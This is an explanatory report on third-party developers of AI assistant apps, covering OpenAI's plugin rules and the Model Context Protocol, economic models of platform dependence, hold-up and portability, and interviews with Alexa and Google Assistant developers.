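# Platform dependence and bargaining power among third-party developers of AI assistant apps

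## How assistant apps reach their users

An assistant app is software by an outside developer that people use through an AI assistant. For example, someone who tells ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, that they want to buy a house may see a map of listings from the property site Zillow in the chat, without opening Zillow's site. Amazon calls such apps skills. OpenAI has called them plugins, GPTs and apps, and now calls them plugins again. The term also covers a complete assistant that a firm offers through another company's service, such as a chatbot on WhatsApp.

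An assistant platform is a service that lets outsiders offer AI assistant apps, and third-party developers are the people and firms that build for the platform without owning it. The platform's owner admits or refuses each app, controls where users see it and sets the rules on payment. In return, developers get an audience that few of them could assemble alone. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A developer who comes to rely on that audience is less able to object when the owner changes the rules, and the owner may also sell a product that competes with the app.

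### The platforms

Voice assistants, chiefly Amazon's Alexa, were the first to accept third-party apps in large numbers. A user speaks a request and usually hears one answer, so a developer whose app does not supply that answer gets nothing from the request. Chat assistants (ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot) have a screen, so they can list apps in a directory or open one during a conversation. Firms also run assistants on messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, where users write to the assistants much as they would to any other contact.

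On phones, assistant apps reach users mainly through Apple's App Store and Google Play. ChatGPT is an app there like any other, so OpenAI, which runs its own app store, is also a third-party developer in Apple's. That position can cause friction with Apple. *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, relays a report by the trade site Storyboard18 that OpenAI had asked an outside law firm about its options against Apple. OpenAI had expected a partnership between the two companies to bring in billions of dollars a year in subscriptions, but it had not done so.

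### From Alexa skills to ChatGPT plugins

Amazon opened Alexa to outside developers in June 2015. Google followed with "actions" for its Assistant in late 2016 and shut down the conversational ones in June 2023. OpenAI announced the first ChatGPT plugins on March 23, 2023, with Expedia, Instacart and Zapier among the first dozen, according to the software vendor Blobr's blog. About a year later it dropped plugins in favour of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up with particular instructions and files. It had opened a store for custom GPTs in January 2024.

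OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) announced the next format, interactive apps inside the chat, on October 6, 2025. Booking.com, Canva, Spotify, Zillow and three other companies were pilot partners, and other developers were offered a development kit. OpenAI put the audience at over 800 million. Two years earlier it had been 100 million a week, according to the programmer Simon Willison's notes on the keynote speech. *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) announced on December 17 that OpenAI was accepting apps from any developer and had opened a directory where users could search for them.

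At its yearly developer conference on September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced plugin extensions, which let apps have their own place in ChatGPT's sidebar and full working panels beside the conversation. It also announced automatic app recommendations in conversations and a Marketplace where large customers can buy partners' software. Dan Shipper (2026), reviewing the day's launches in *Vibe Check*, took them to mean that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to become an operating system for work. OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs and points their creators to plugins. A developer who had followed ChatGPT from the start would have built in three formats in under four years.

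### How the connection works

Since October 2025, OpenAI has built ChatGPT's apps on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data, which Anthropic published in November 2024. The developer runs a server, a program that offers a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The assistant, or host, connects to the server, fetches the list and gives the descriptions to its language model. When a user makes a request that one of the tools could handle, the model writes a call, such as a search of the user's notes for the word "launch". The host sends the call to the server, which runs it against the developer's database, and the model uses the result in its reply. The Model Context Protocol project compares the standard to a USB-C port. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all support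 it. Developers were downloading its software kits more than 97 million times a month by December 2025, when the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog announced that Anthropic was handing the standard to a fund under the Linux Foundation.

In principle, one server can work with several assistants. Under the architecture in the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, however, the host controls which connections to permit, enforces the rules on security and consent, and gathers the context that the model sees. OpenAI can therefore adopt the standard in full and still refuse any particular app.

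### One app's path through ChatGPT

OpenAI's manual for developers, *Upload and submit your plugin*, uses the example of an invented app called Acme Notes, which searches and summarises a user's notes in an Acme workspace. Under the rules of November 2026, Acme would start by verifying its identity and uploading a package with the app's name, description, icons and server address. It would prove that it controls the server by posting a code on the same domain. OpenAI's software would then scan the description and every tool. Acme would also give reviewers a test account, a video, five requests that the app should handle and three that it should decline. For example, the app should find notes about a product launch, but should not transfer $100 or delete all the user's notes.

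If OpenAI approves the app, Acme chooses the publication date. If OpenAI rejects it, Acme can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal by replying to the rejection email. OpenAI continues to check the app afterwards. It scans the server every day, keeps new tools out of use until they pass its checks, and may remove the app if it later finds that the app breaks its rules.

Acme Notes now has a page in the directory, which users can browse by categories such as Popular. Appearing in conversations is more valuable. ChatGPT may suggest an app there, and once a user has installed it, ChatGPT uses it unprompted whenever a request seems relevant, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. In December 2025 OpenAI named some signals it was testing for suggestions, including the content of the conversation, patterns of app use and the user's preferences. Under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, developers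 may not write descriptions to make the model prefer one app over another. Apps with "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction" can earn directory placement and suggestions, but the guidelines set no threshold for either quality, so Acme can improve its product without knowing whether that will be enough.

Suppose ChatGPT suggests Acme Notes to someone planning a launch. The user installs it, signs in to an Acme account and reviews the permissions the app requests. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the user can then have ChatGPT ask before every step, let it read without asking, or let it also take low-risk actions without asking. When a step needs approval, ChatGPT shows a card with the proposed action and buttons to allow or refuse it. The model then searches the notes, opens the ones that match and writes a summary with links.

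Acme receives the search terms, whatever context ChatGPT sends, and basic details such as the user's approximate location. OpenAI bars apps from requesting the whole chat history or reconstructing it. Its own systems handle both the conversation and the app's answer, and it may train its models on what apps return to users of its consumer plans who have left the relevant setting on.

Acme gets the least from OpenAI on payment. A notes service typically earns its money from subscriptions, but OpenAI lets apps sell only physical goods, normally through a checkout on the seller's own website. Acme may let existing subscribers sign in. It may also explain that a feature needs a better plan and link to a page describing the plans, but it may not link to a checkout or start an upgrade. Lawyers call it steering when an app tells its users that they can buy elsewhere or links them there, and OpenAI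 allows a little of it. Acme also may not charge people extra for coming through ChatGPT, or give them a worse version of a feature than its own site offers.

In October 2025, OpenAI said it would "soon" share details on how developers could earn money. At the September 2026 conference, it still announced no billing system or revenue split, according to 張, who cites TechCrunch's coverage. OpenAI therefore has no general commission (a share of each sale) yet, and most software developers make no sales inside ChatGPT. However, more than 30 partners, including Adobe, Figma and Salesforce, sell to corporate customers through the Marketplace, where eligible customers can spend money they have already committed to OpenAI.

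### Five decisions

What Acme Notes can earn from ChatGPT turns on five decisions by OpenAI, and the owners of other assistant platforms make the same five in some form:

- Whether to admit the app, and to keep it. Review screens out impostors and broken software, so users have more reason to try an unknown name, but a rejection or removal cuts the developer off from every user of the platform at once.
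- How visible to make it. A suggestion at the right moment brings in users without any spending on advertising, while an app that ChatGPT never suggests can sit in the directory almost unused.
- On what terms the developer gets paid. A ready-made checkout saves a small firm work and may raise sales; a commission lowers the income from each sale, and a ban on digital sales removes it.
- How much usage data to share. Tight limits make people more willing to connect their accounts, but they also leave the developer guessing at what users wanted when the app failed them.
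- Whether to offer a rival product. The owner's version can bring more people to do this kind of work in the assistant, some of whom will want a specialist tool, or it can take the developer's users.

Notes apps already face competition from OpenAI itself. At the September conference, OpenAI launched Space, a place to store and share files inside ChatGPT, along with its own apps for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Shipper described the suite as a replacement for Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. He also found that when OpenAI's agent edited a Google document through a web browser, the changes appeared slowly, but the lag was gone in OpenAI's own documents, an advantage that outside developers would struggle to match.

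Under the guidelines, OpenAI also expects apps to offer functions "not natively supported by the products' built-in capabilities". Read literally, that would let OpenAI reject Acme Notes once ChatGPT's own documents do the same job. OpenAI does not seem to apply this expectation so strictly. Adobe's image editor is available in ChatGPT, although ChatGPT also makes and edits images, and Notion was among OpenAI's launch partners for another product the day Space came out.

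### Dependence and bargaining power

Platform dependence is the share of a developer's income that would disappear if one platform withdrew access or worsened its terms. A hypothetical developer, Acme Notes, earns $10,000 a month, $7,000 of it from subscribers who use the service mostly through ChatGPT. If OpenAI removed the app, and subscribers who account for half of that $7,000 moved to Acme's website, Acme would lose $3,500 a month. Its dependence for a complete loss of access is therefore 35%, which is less than the 70% of revenue that passes through ChatGPT. The $6,500 a month that Acme would still earn is its outside option, which is what a party has left if there is no agreement.

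Bargaining power is the ability to obtain a larger share of the value that two parties create together. It depends heavily on how their outside options compare. If Acme leaves, OpenAI loses little because it still has other notes apps. OpenAI can therefore offer worse terms and expect Acme to accept them as long as they leave Acme with more than $6,500. A famous app like Spotify can get better terms, because if enough people expect to find it in ChatGPT, its departure would hurt OpenAI too.

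A developer can try to improve its outside option by offering the same app on several platforms, which economists call multihoming. Adobe, for example, has a ChatGPT plugin that brought together more than 70 tools in August 2026 (Oberoi, 2026, *Stop jumping between Adobe apps with this new ChatGPT plugin*), and it also plans improvements on Claude and Slack (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Adobe Announces More Interactive Editing Controls Are Coming for its Plugin*). OpenAI cannot take away the income from customers who would switch to Claude to keep using Adobe's tools. The strategy helps only to the extent that users would switch and the developer can preserve the app's value on the other platform. Adobe is also an easy case because it can fall back on its own programs and millions of direct subscribers.

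### Customers and models

Developers can depend on an AI company in a second way, as their supplier. A firm that builds its own assistant usually rents the underlying language model and pays by the amount of text processed. If the supplier raises its prices or retires the model, the firm's costs go up or its product gets worse. But the firm still has its customers, and it can switch to a competing model after some rewriting and retesting. Rewriting does not help a developer that has lost its channel to users, because people who know an app only through ChatGPT may not know where else to find it.

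Acme Notes needs no model of its own because ChatGPT's model generates the replies. Other developers rely on the same company for both their model and their access to users, and OpenAI's "Sign in with ChatGPT" ties the two more closely together. It lets Plus and Pro subscribers use their AI allowance in 16 partner products, including Notion and Cognition's coding agent, Devin, as 張 reported. The partner gains users who already have an account and do not have to pay again for the AI. But OpenAI now supplies the login, the computing and some of the customers, and it sells a coding agent, Codex, that competes with Devin. A change of terms could affect Cognition's costs and sales at the same time.

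One company can both supply a developer's model and control its access to customers. A strong model attracts firms that want to rent it, and it also attracts the public to the owner's assistant, which in turn draws developers looking for customers. Anthropic and Google are in much the same position as OpenAI. On WhatsApp, however, a firm can run its assistant on any company's model, so Meta, WhatsApp's owner, controls the firm's access to customers even if it does not supply the model.

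## What economic models predict

Economists can use models to calculate how much a better outside option is worth to a developer, but the results depend on assumptions about users, developers and platforms. The models cannot show how well those assumptions fit ChatGPT or WhatsApp, and most of the numbers below are illustrations.

### Dividing the gain from an agreement

The usual starting point is a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each party to an agreement receives its outside option, and the two divide whatever remains, which economists call the gain from agreement. Let V be the value that a developer and a platform's owner create together, d the developer's outside option, b the owner's, and θ the fraction of the gain that goes to the developer. Then

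developer's income = d + θ(V − d − b)

Suppose an app creates value of 100 a month on platform A. Without an agreement, the developer would earn 20 through its own website, and A's owner would earn 40 because many users would settle for substitute apps. The gain from an agreement is therefore 100 − 20 − 40 = 40. If they split it equally, the developer gets 20 + 20 = 40 and the owner gets 60. The owner's outside option matters as much as the developer's. If the app had no good substitutes and the owner would earn only 10 without it, the developer would get 55.

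Now the developer also offers the app on platform B. If A's users would follow the app there, the developer's outside option rises to, say, 50. The gain from agreeing with A shrinks to 10, and the developer gets 50 + 5 = 55. The terms improve because users would switch if the app left A, even if none ever do. If the second version costs 8 to build and maintain, the developer ends up with 47, which is 7 more than before.

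Suppose instead that A's users would stay and pick a substitute, but B has users of its own who bring in 15. The developer earns that 15 whether or not it agrees with A, so it raises V and d equally and leaves the gain unchanged. The developer still gets 40 from A, and 55 in total.

| Before the cost of a second version | A only | A and B, users would follow | A and B, users would stay |
|---|---|---|---|
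| Income without an agreement with A | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Gain from agreeing with A | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Income with the agreement | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Dependence on A | 50% | 9% | 36% |

A developer whose users would stay on A if it removed the app has spread its risk but gained no bargaining power. Its dependence on A falls from 50% to 36% only because its total income is larger. It would still lose 20 from the removal, and A's owner can still take 60.

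Most developers probably fall somewhere between these cases. With an equal split, the developer keeps half of any improvement in its outside option. A second version that costs 8 is therefore worth building for leverage alone only if it raises the outside option by more than 16, just over half of the 30 it adds when users would follow. If it added only 10, the developer would get 45, or 37 after costs, and would do better to stay on A alone unless B brought in customers of its own.

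All of this assumes that the owner bargains, but most developers accept or refuse a published set of rules. In the formula, θ is then 0, and the developer gets no more than its outside option. A better outside option would raise its income one for one only if the owner tailored the offer to that developer, because one small developer's alternatives will not change rules that apply to everyone. A developer should get better terms only if enough developers would leave, or if the owner wants its app enough to make an exception.

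### Users who stay put

Whether users would follow an app is also a central question in the theory of platforms that connect two groups, such as buyers and sellers. In *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, Armstrong modelled a case in which one group joins every platform and each member of the other group uses only one, which economists call a competitive bottleneck. If platform A's users use only A, a developer that wants to reach them has to deal with A, however many other platforms it has joined. Armstrong described this as "monopoly power over providing access" to those users. The platforms compete hard for users and pass on to them, through low prices, much of what they collect from the other group.

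Armstrong and Wright (2007), in *Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts*, found that this pattern arises by itself when sellers see the platforms as interchangeable and buyers do not. AI assistants may well fit that description, because developers see ChatGPT and Claude as two places to find customers, while many users have a favourite.

A bottleneck platform can still charge developers low fees. Makers of personal-computer operating systems charge developers little or nothing for access and charge the users, most of whom have only one system. Belleflamme and Peitz (2018), in *Platform Competition*, show that this is compatible with the bottleneck model, because an owner may want the apps so much that it charges little for access. OpenAI's current arrangement, with paid subscriptions for users and no general commission for developers, looks similar. The lack of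 a commission is therefore weak evidence that developers have bargaining power.

Belleflamme and Peitz tested the common belief that sellers lose when they can join several platforms, because the platforms then stop competing for them. They compared a market where buyers and sellers each use one of two platforms with a market where sellers may use both. Fees for the two groups always moved in opposite directions, but sellers did not always pay more. Sellers were more likely to gain when they saw the platforms as more different and when buyers valued their presence less. Whenever the platforms profited from making sellers use only one platform, buyers were worse off.

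In these models each user has one platform, but people can easily keep two assistants on a phone. A line of work that Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole began in 2003 deals with buyers who belong to several platforms. *Multihoming and oligopolistic platform competition*, by Teh, Liu and colleagues, extended it to any number of platforms. In their model, platforms charge a fee on each transaction, buyers and sellers can join as many platforms as they like, and the buyer chooses which platform to use for each purchase. A seller that quits an expensive platform loses a sale only if the buyer insists on using that platform.

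How much sellers pay depends on how loyal buyers are to a particular platform. When buyers are very loyal, the outcome resembles the competitive bottleneck even though everybody has joined every platform. When they have little loyalty, sellers can leave, and competition pushes total fees down close to cost. Another platform's entry always lowers the total fee, but who benefits depends on the buyers, because platforms compete harder for sellers when most buyers use several platforms and harder for buyers when most use one. Having users who also have Claude installed therefore doesn't give an assistant app's developer enough bargaining power unless those users are willing to open Claude for that particular task.

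### When competing platforms charge more

Teh and colleagues take the sellers' products as given. If developers instead choose whether to build at all, offering the same app on every platform can leave them worse off as a group. *Platform Competition and App Development* (Jeon and Rey, 2024) models two phone platforms that first set their commissions. Developers then learn their costs and decide what to build. Finally, the platforms set prices for consumers, each of whom joins one platform.

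If platform A raises its commission, it earns more from each sale but discourages some developers. When developers decide about each platform separately, only A loses their apps, and Jeon and Rey find that competition leads to the commission that is best for consumers. If developers instead build once and release everywhere, they decide whether to build based on their combined income from both platforms. A higher commission on A then deprives its rival, B, of apps too, which makes B a weaker competitor for consumers. Each platform owner therefore has a reason to raise its commission above the level that is best for consumers.

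In one of Jeon and Rey's illustrations, an app's profit is twice its benefit to consumers, and development costs are spread evenly. The best commission for consumers is 25%. If half of the developers can port their apps between platforms for free, competing platforms charge 62.5%, and each has a quarter fewer apps than if no developer could. If all developers can, the commission reaches 100% and no apps are developed. A single company that owned both platforms would charge 25%. Adding more platforms makes the outcome worse, because each has a smaller share of consumers and gains less from encouraging apps that its rivals will also have.

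Jeon and Rey point out that the big Chinese phone makers, which compete fiercely and run their own app stores, charge developers a 50% commission. That fits their theory, but it is one market, and other features of that market could explain the rate.

The Model Context Protocol moves AI assistants toward the situation that Jeon and Rey warn about, since one server can work with several assistants. Other parts of their model fit assistants less well, because people choose one phone but can use two assistants at once. The result also depends on how platforms charge. If they charge a wholesale price instead of a percentage, app development no longer stops entirely, and if they charge fixed fees, the main result fails. Still, one developer's interest can conflict with the interest of developers as a group. The developer in the earlier example gained 15, before costs, by offering its app on B,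 but if every developer did the same, both owners would have less reason to keep their commissions low.

Jeon and Rey think that competition between app stores on the same platform is a more promising remedy, provided that the terms of access are regulated. In *App Platform Model*, Anderson and Bedre Defolie (2025) model a single platform and find that capping its commission brings in more apps but reduces the number of consumers who join.

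### Hold-up

In the models discussed so far, the developer has something to sell before bargaining starts. Often, though, it has to build for one platform before bargaining, which weakens its position.

Suppose Acme Notes would have to spend 35 on writing tool descriptions, testing them against ChatGPT's model and designing a panel for the sidebar. The result would be worth 50 on ChatGPT and 10 anywhere else, so the work is worth doing. Before starting, Acme would refuse any deal that paid less than 35. Once it has spent the money, it would get only 10 by leaving. If OpenAI then reopens the terms, has no outside option of its own and splits the 40 gained by staying on ChatGPT equally with Acme, Acme gets 10 + 20 = 30 and loses 5. If Acme expects this, it does not build, and OpenAI loses its share as well.

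Economists call this hold-up. The classic account is Klein, Crawford and Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). They call the 40 by which Acme's work is worth more on ChatGPT than elsewhere a quasi-rent, which the other side can try to capture once the investment is made. They expected one firm to own both sides more often as assets became more specialised, because the cost of contracting against this behaviour would rise faster than the cost of common ownership. For an app developer, common ownership means selling the company to the platform's owner. The main alternative is an enforceable long-term contract.

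In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart based a theory of ownership on the fact that contracts cannot cover everything. In their theory, whoever owns an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open, so ownership determines whose investments are safe. The owner of an assistant platform can therefore change its directory, suggestions and permissions after developers have built their apps.

A platform owner might restrain itself because it will need developers in the future. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, model this as reciprocity, in which developers invest less after a platform treats them badly and the platform may adjust in response. They compared their simulation with the history of Apple's App Store from 2008 to 2024 and scored the simulation 43 out of 51 on their own scale. This shows that reciprocity can describe that history, but not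 how much it restrained Apple.

### Xie's model of portable records

Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, applies the theory of hold-up to platforms that host or distribute AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for users. The remedy that Xie examines is portability. A developer's investment includes connections to other software, tests, a record of completed tasks and the memory that users have allowed the agent to keep. Much of its value depends on things that the platform holds, such as the app's reputation there and its history of assigned tasks. The model has a platform A, where the developers start, and a platform B, where they could go. Events take place in this order:

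1. A decides what share of its record a developer may take away, from p = 0 (nothing) to p = 1 (everything feasible), and how reliably to verify the record.
2. B decides how much of an imported record it will recognise.
3. Each developer chooses an amount of investment, e, which costs ce²/2, so that every further unit costs more than the last.
4. A sees the investments and sets its fees, or changes how it assigns tasks, which can have the same effect on developers' income.
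5. Each developer stays, moves, or works on both platforms where the rules allow it.

Xie assumes that platform owner A can commit to portability rules but not to fees, because a rule about which records count is easy to check, whereas the right fee depends on future computing costs, safety incidents and demand. Without this assumption, portability would protect nobody, because the owner could rewrite its export rules as easily as its commission.

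In step 4, A takes everything above the developer's outside option. That option is r(p)e, where r(p) is what a unit of investment would earn away from A. In step 3 the developer, who expects this, compares the return on one more unit, r(p), with its cost, ce, and stops when they are equal. So

e = r(p)/c

In Xie's numerical example, the developer's return is r(p) = r₀ + μp, where p is the degree of portability, and it invests r(p)/c. Xie sets r₀ = 0.8, μ = 2 and c = 4. The developer could earn r₀ elsewhere from its code, skills and own customers alone. With no portability, it invests 0.8/4 = 0.20. At p = 0.42, its return is 0.8 + 0.84 = 1.64, and it invests 1.64/4 = 0.41.

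In Xie's model, the investment level that is best for the platform and its developers together is about 0.65. Developers invest less than this for two reasons. The platform takes part of what an app earns (hold-up), and an app can add value to other apps without its developer being paid for it. A payment app, for example, lets a purchasing agent complete an order instead of merely recommending one. At p = 0.225, the developer's outside return equals what an extra unit of investment earns through its own app, so hold-up no longer reduces investment at the margin. The developer still invests only 0.31 because it ignores the benefit to other apps. Closing that part of the gap requires a subsidy, a share of joint revenue or still more portability.

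### Why a platform might let developers leave

Portability costs A money because A has to leave developers with more income, but it can still raise A's profit by inducing them to build more. With Xie's functions, a small increase in portability from p = 0 adds value at a rate of about 12.5 and costs A about 2.4 in income left with developers. At p = 0.42, the rate of added value falls to about 5.5, slightly less than the combined cost of the extra income left with developers, business lost to rivals and harm from unreliable records. A therefore chooses a level of about 0.42 when records are 75% reliable. Its profit is then about 8.8 instead of 6.8, and each developer's profit rises from 0.08 to 0.34. Counting everyone's gains, the best level is about 0.84.

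This result depends on the benefit to other apps, which Xie gives a weight of 8. Under the same formulas, A would allow no portability if the weight were below about 0.6, and full portability if it were above about 27. An owner following the model would therefore protect developers of payment, identity or permission tools, which many other apps need, before developers of stand-alone products such as Acme Notes. It would also offer little protection if developers responded weakly to it, or if they already had most of their value elsewhere.

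Xie's assumption that A takes everything above the outside option is also extreme. The result survives if developers keep part of the gain, as in Nash's solution, but it gets smaller. With an equal split, Xie's formula gives an investment of about 0.49 with no portability and 0.56 at p = 0.42, so portability adds 0.07 instead of 0.21. (The formula is generous to developers, since each one counts half of all the value that its work adds to other apps.)

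A multi-platform strategy raises r₀, what the developer could earn without A's permission, because the developer already has code and experience on B. If r₀ were 1.2, investment would be 0.30 with no portability. Xie expects platform owners to offer less formal portability to such developers, who need it less. But the app's reputation, user permissions and history of assigned tasks may still stay on A.

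B also has to accept the record. If B recognised only half of it, investment at p = 0.42 would be about 0.31. B might also announce generous recognition and withdraw it later, which would be hold-up by the second platform. If both owners face fixed costs, each can reasonably wait for the other to act, so nothing happens even when both would gain. Xie considers standards such as MCP only a partial solution, because they make requests readable across platforms but don't carry over a reputation or a user's consent.

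### Portability or a promise on fees

A promise not to raise fees can protect investment as well as portability can. In Xie's example, the developer needs an additional return of 0.84 on each unit to raise investment from 0.20 to 0.41. A could provide this with portability of 0.42, a fee promise worth 0.84, or a mixture of the two. If developers believe both promises, they invest the same amount either way, so A's choice depends on which costs it less.

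Binding promises to developers can cause problems when the platform owner later has good reason to change its policies. A permanent cap on commissions could not adjust to rising computing costs. A guarantee that users will keep seeing an app would stop the owner from removing it if it became unsafe or started to fail. A ban on first-party products could block a feature that works better as part of the assistant. Xie also cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita in which governance rules protect producers' investment but hinder efficient fee changes and upgrades.

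With portability, the owner can still do all these things, but the developer can leave. Portability has different drawbacks. Rivals can free-ride, because B receives an app that became good partly through A's users and spending. An old record may mislead B after the underlying AI model has changed. Records can also be forged or contain private information.

Better verification reduces some of those risks, but it also makes B more willing to accept developers, so A has to leave developers more income to keep them. Xie constructs one example in which better verification leads A to offer more portability and another in which it leads A to offer less.

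Under Xie's rule, the platform owner combines fee guarantees and portability so that one more unit of protection costs the same through either. A short fee guarantee suits work that will pay for itself by a known date, while portability suits records that stay useful for a long time in ways nobody can specify in advance. Users' memories should be moved only if the users agree.

In Xie's model, platform A usually grants too little portability, because it counts income left with developers and business lost to rivals as costs, although other people receive that money. It can grant too much when developers' leaving causes real waste or harm that A does not bear, such as duplicated infrastructure or security problems spread over several platforms. For this to happen in the numerical example, such costs would have to grow at a rate of more than about 5.3 as portability increased around p = 0.42,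 which is nearly as much as all the extra value from investment at that point. With other parameters, the threshold could be much lower.

### What nobody has measured

Xie describes the numerical example as an illustration, not a calibration to any platform. The values of 8 for benefits to other apps and 2 for the strength of portability are not based on data. The main model also omits price competition between platforms like A, self-preferencing (an owner's favouring of its own products), the entry of new developers and users' choice of platform. Acme Notes may worry most about OpenAI's own documents, which the model does not include.

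Xie ran one experiment, in which five small open AI models played the developer. They made 576 valid choices, some of them about how much to invest under different rules. The correct choice under either kind of protection was to invest an average of 1.33 units more than without it, but the models invested no more. Across all tasks, they found the best answer only 23% of the time. Xie does not count this as evidence about markets, and it mainly shows that those models were bad at the arithmetic.

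Better evidence would have to come from a platform. Xie proposes that a platform owner randomly assign newly admitted developers fee guarantees of different lengths and compare how much they build and test before any fee changes. A trial of portability would need a second platform that accepts the records, since being able to download them would not by itself improve anyone's outside option. If fee guarantees raised investment but an equally valuable right to leave did not, that would cast doubt on Xie's central mechanism.

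## What developers report in interviews

Researchers and journalists have interviewed developers about some of the questions the models leave open. Interviews can show how a platform exercises power over a developer, including which decisions it makes and how they affect the developer's business, but they are a poor way to measure how often this happens.

The most detailed study covers voice assistants. Abdi, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant*, interviewed 30 people who had built Alexa skills or Google actions. The researchers recruited them through contact details in the two companies' stores and through a developers' network in London. Fifteen were professionals, meaning they had at some point built a voice app as part of their main job, and fifteen were hobbyists. Half had built only one app, and games were the most common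 kind.

The interviews averaged 30 minutes. The researchers used the first three to improve their questions and analysed the other 27. Two researchers labelled passages in the first transcript by topic, revised the labels using the second, and applied the final list to the rest. They then looked for themes across the labelled passages. The researchers quote professionals more than hobbyists because hobbyists' answers were often short or vague. One professional, identified as P21, supplies most of the evidence on money and power.

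### More users, less income

"We're entirely reliant on them for access to our customers," P21 said of the platforms. Amazon's Alexa Developer Rewards program, which began in 2017, made monthly payments to the makers of popular skills. P21's business received nearly 30,000 a month from it at the peak (the study gives no currency). By the time of the interview, the business was lucky to get more than 1,000, although its apps had many more users than before.

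Bloomberg's *Amazon to Stop Paying Developers to Create Apps For Alexa* (2024) gives some of Amazon's side. A person familiar with the matter said Amazon started shrinking the pool in 2020, while trying to stem Alexa's losses, and that the apps it paid for generally earned it little. Amazon closed the program at the end of June 2024. Its spokesperson, Lauren Raemhild, said the program and a related offer of free cloud credits had "run their course" and that fewer than 1% of developers were using them.

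The cuts fit the definition of hold-up, since P21's business had already built its apps. But Amazon was withdrawing a subsidy from apps that made it little money, not taking a larger share of a profit, so a promise to let developers leave with their records would not have kept the payments going.

Sales to users did not fill the gap. Google banned advertising in its actions, and Amazon did not yet allow it in skills, so developers were left with purchases inside the app. P21 estimated that two-thirds of users dropped out when they had to connect to the skill, and another two-thirds during payment, after they had already said they wanted to buy. If both rates applied, about one in nine willing buyers would finish.

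P21 also struggled to get more than 1% of users to link an account. That may be the study's most important number for bargaining power, because linked accounts let developers learn who their customers are without going through Amazon. A developer with a large audience on Alexa could be unable to contact almost all of those users after leaving.

Almost none of the hobbyists had earned any money, though some had received cloud credits, T-shirts or socks from Amazon. One professional, P22, had given up an independent business for a job at a bank, and remembered a speaker at a voice-gaming conference who was making "dozens of dollars a month" after four or five years.

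Alexa worked better for companies that did not need it to bring in revenue. P23, who built voice apps for large firms, said that moving half a percent of a company's callers from its call centre to Alexa saved thousands a day. The people happiest with Amazon were mostly hobbyists, or established agencies and companies that clients or Amazon paid to build apps.

### Reviewers, contacts and rival products

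Amazon and Google review each voice app before publishing it, a step called certification. Developers agreed that ordinary apps usually got through and that unusual features caused most of the problems. An Alexa review could take a day or two, or two weeks. P21 described arguing with reviewers who suddenly objected to something that had been in a skill for two years and had passed many times. P22 submitted the same skill in several countries and found that French and Mexican reviewers rejected it for different reasons.

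Review could delay a legitimate business for weeks, and there is independent evidence that it was unreliable. In an experiment that Abdi and colleagues cite, other researchers submitted 615 rule-breaking voice apps to the two stores. All of the Alexa skills passed, as did 39% of the Google actions.

Most of the professional Alexa developers got around the problem through contacts at Amazon. P23 said that having a couple of Amazon employees' email addresses could sometimes speed things up. When P22 mentioned at a developer event that they were working on a skill for a celebrity, an Amazon employee's manner changed at once, and P22 left with a contact's email address and phone number. Hobbyists seldom had the time or money for such events. These accounts fit the bargaining model, in which a platform owner makes exceptions for the few apps it wants.

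Developers without such standing could get Amazon to promote their skills by trying out unreleased features. Promotion mattered because users rarely came across new skills on their own. When P21 asked for evidence that users wanted one of these features, they were told that inventing on customers' behalf was Amazon's job. People who took part told P21 that the feature did not work and never formally launched. P23 also built skills with unfinished features, but nobody at Amazon had briefed the reviewers on those features.

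P21's most serious complaint was that Amazon delayed one of P21's skills, added a rule against one of its features, and then rejected it. About six weeks later, P21 said, an Amazon-owned company launched a skill built on the same feature. The published quotation omits the feature and the company's name, so outsiders cannot check the account. Since a skill usually takes a while to build, the Amazon-owned company was probably already working on its version when the rule changed. Amazon may have changed the rule deliberately to keep out a competitor, or two teams in a large company may not have known of each other's plans.

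A second account of self-preferencing comes from a named source, Christian Mahnke, who runs Ear Reality, a German maker of interactive audio that won an Alexa games competition in 2018. In Lowpass' *Amazon's Alexa+ plans worry voice developers* (2025), he says Alexa used to open Ear Reality's skills when a German user asked for an interactive audiobook. He says Amazon then changed how it handled such requests, and the same words opened Audible, its own audiobook service. The article includes Amazon's replies on other points but not on this one.

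Ear Reality responded by building its own platform, and later concentrated on mobile apps, the web and cars. In 2025 it still reached about 120,000 people a year through Alexa, but they mattered much less to its revenue. Mahnke said Amazon's latest change of direction would mean "basically nothing" for the company. Such a change would have affected P21's business, which reached its customers through the assistants.

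### When the other platform closes

P21 built for Google Assistant as well as Alexa as a form of protection. "Having multiple platforms helps mitigate the imbalance in the relationship," P21 said. This is one developer's judgement, and the study does not report any developer getting better terms from Amazon by also building for Google.

Building for both assistants was fairly easy because of middleware, software that lets the same program run on each. Some middleware also worked with WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, and let developers replace individual parts, such as the one that works out what a user is asking for. But using middleware made developers dependent on its suppliers. P22 said that there had been three main suppliers a year earlier and that Walmart had since bought one.

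Google ended conversational actions, which were voice apps similar to Alexa skills, and offered "app actions" instead. These let a voice command trigger something inside an Android app. The change could save work for companies that already had an Android app, because they no longer had to maintain a separate voice version. Developers who used middleware to run one voice app on every assistant could no longer run it on Google's, and would have to build an Android app to stay there.

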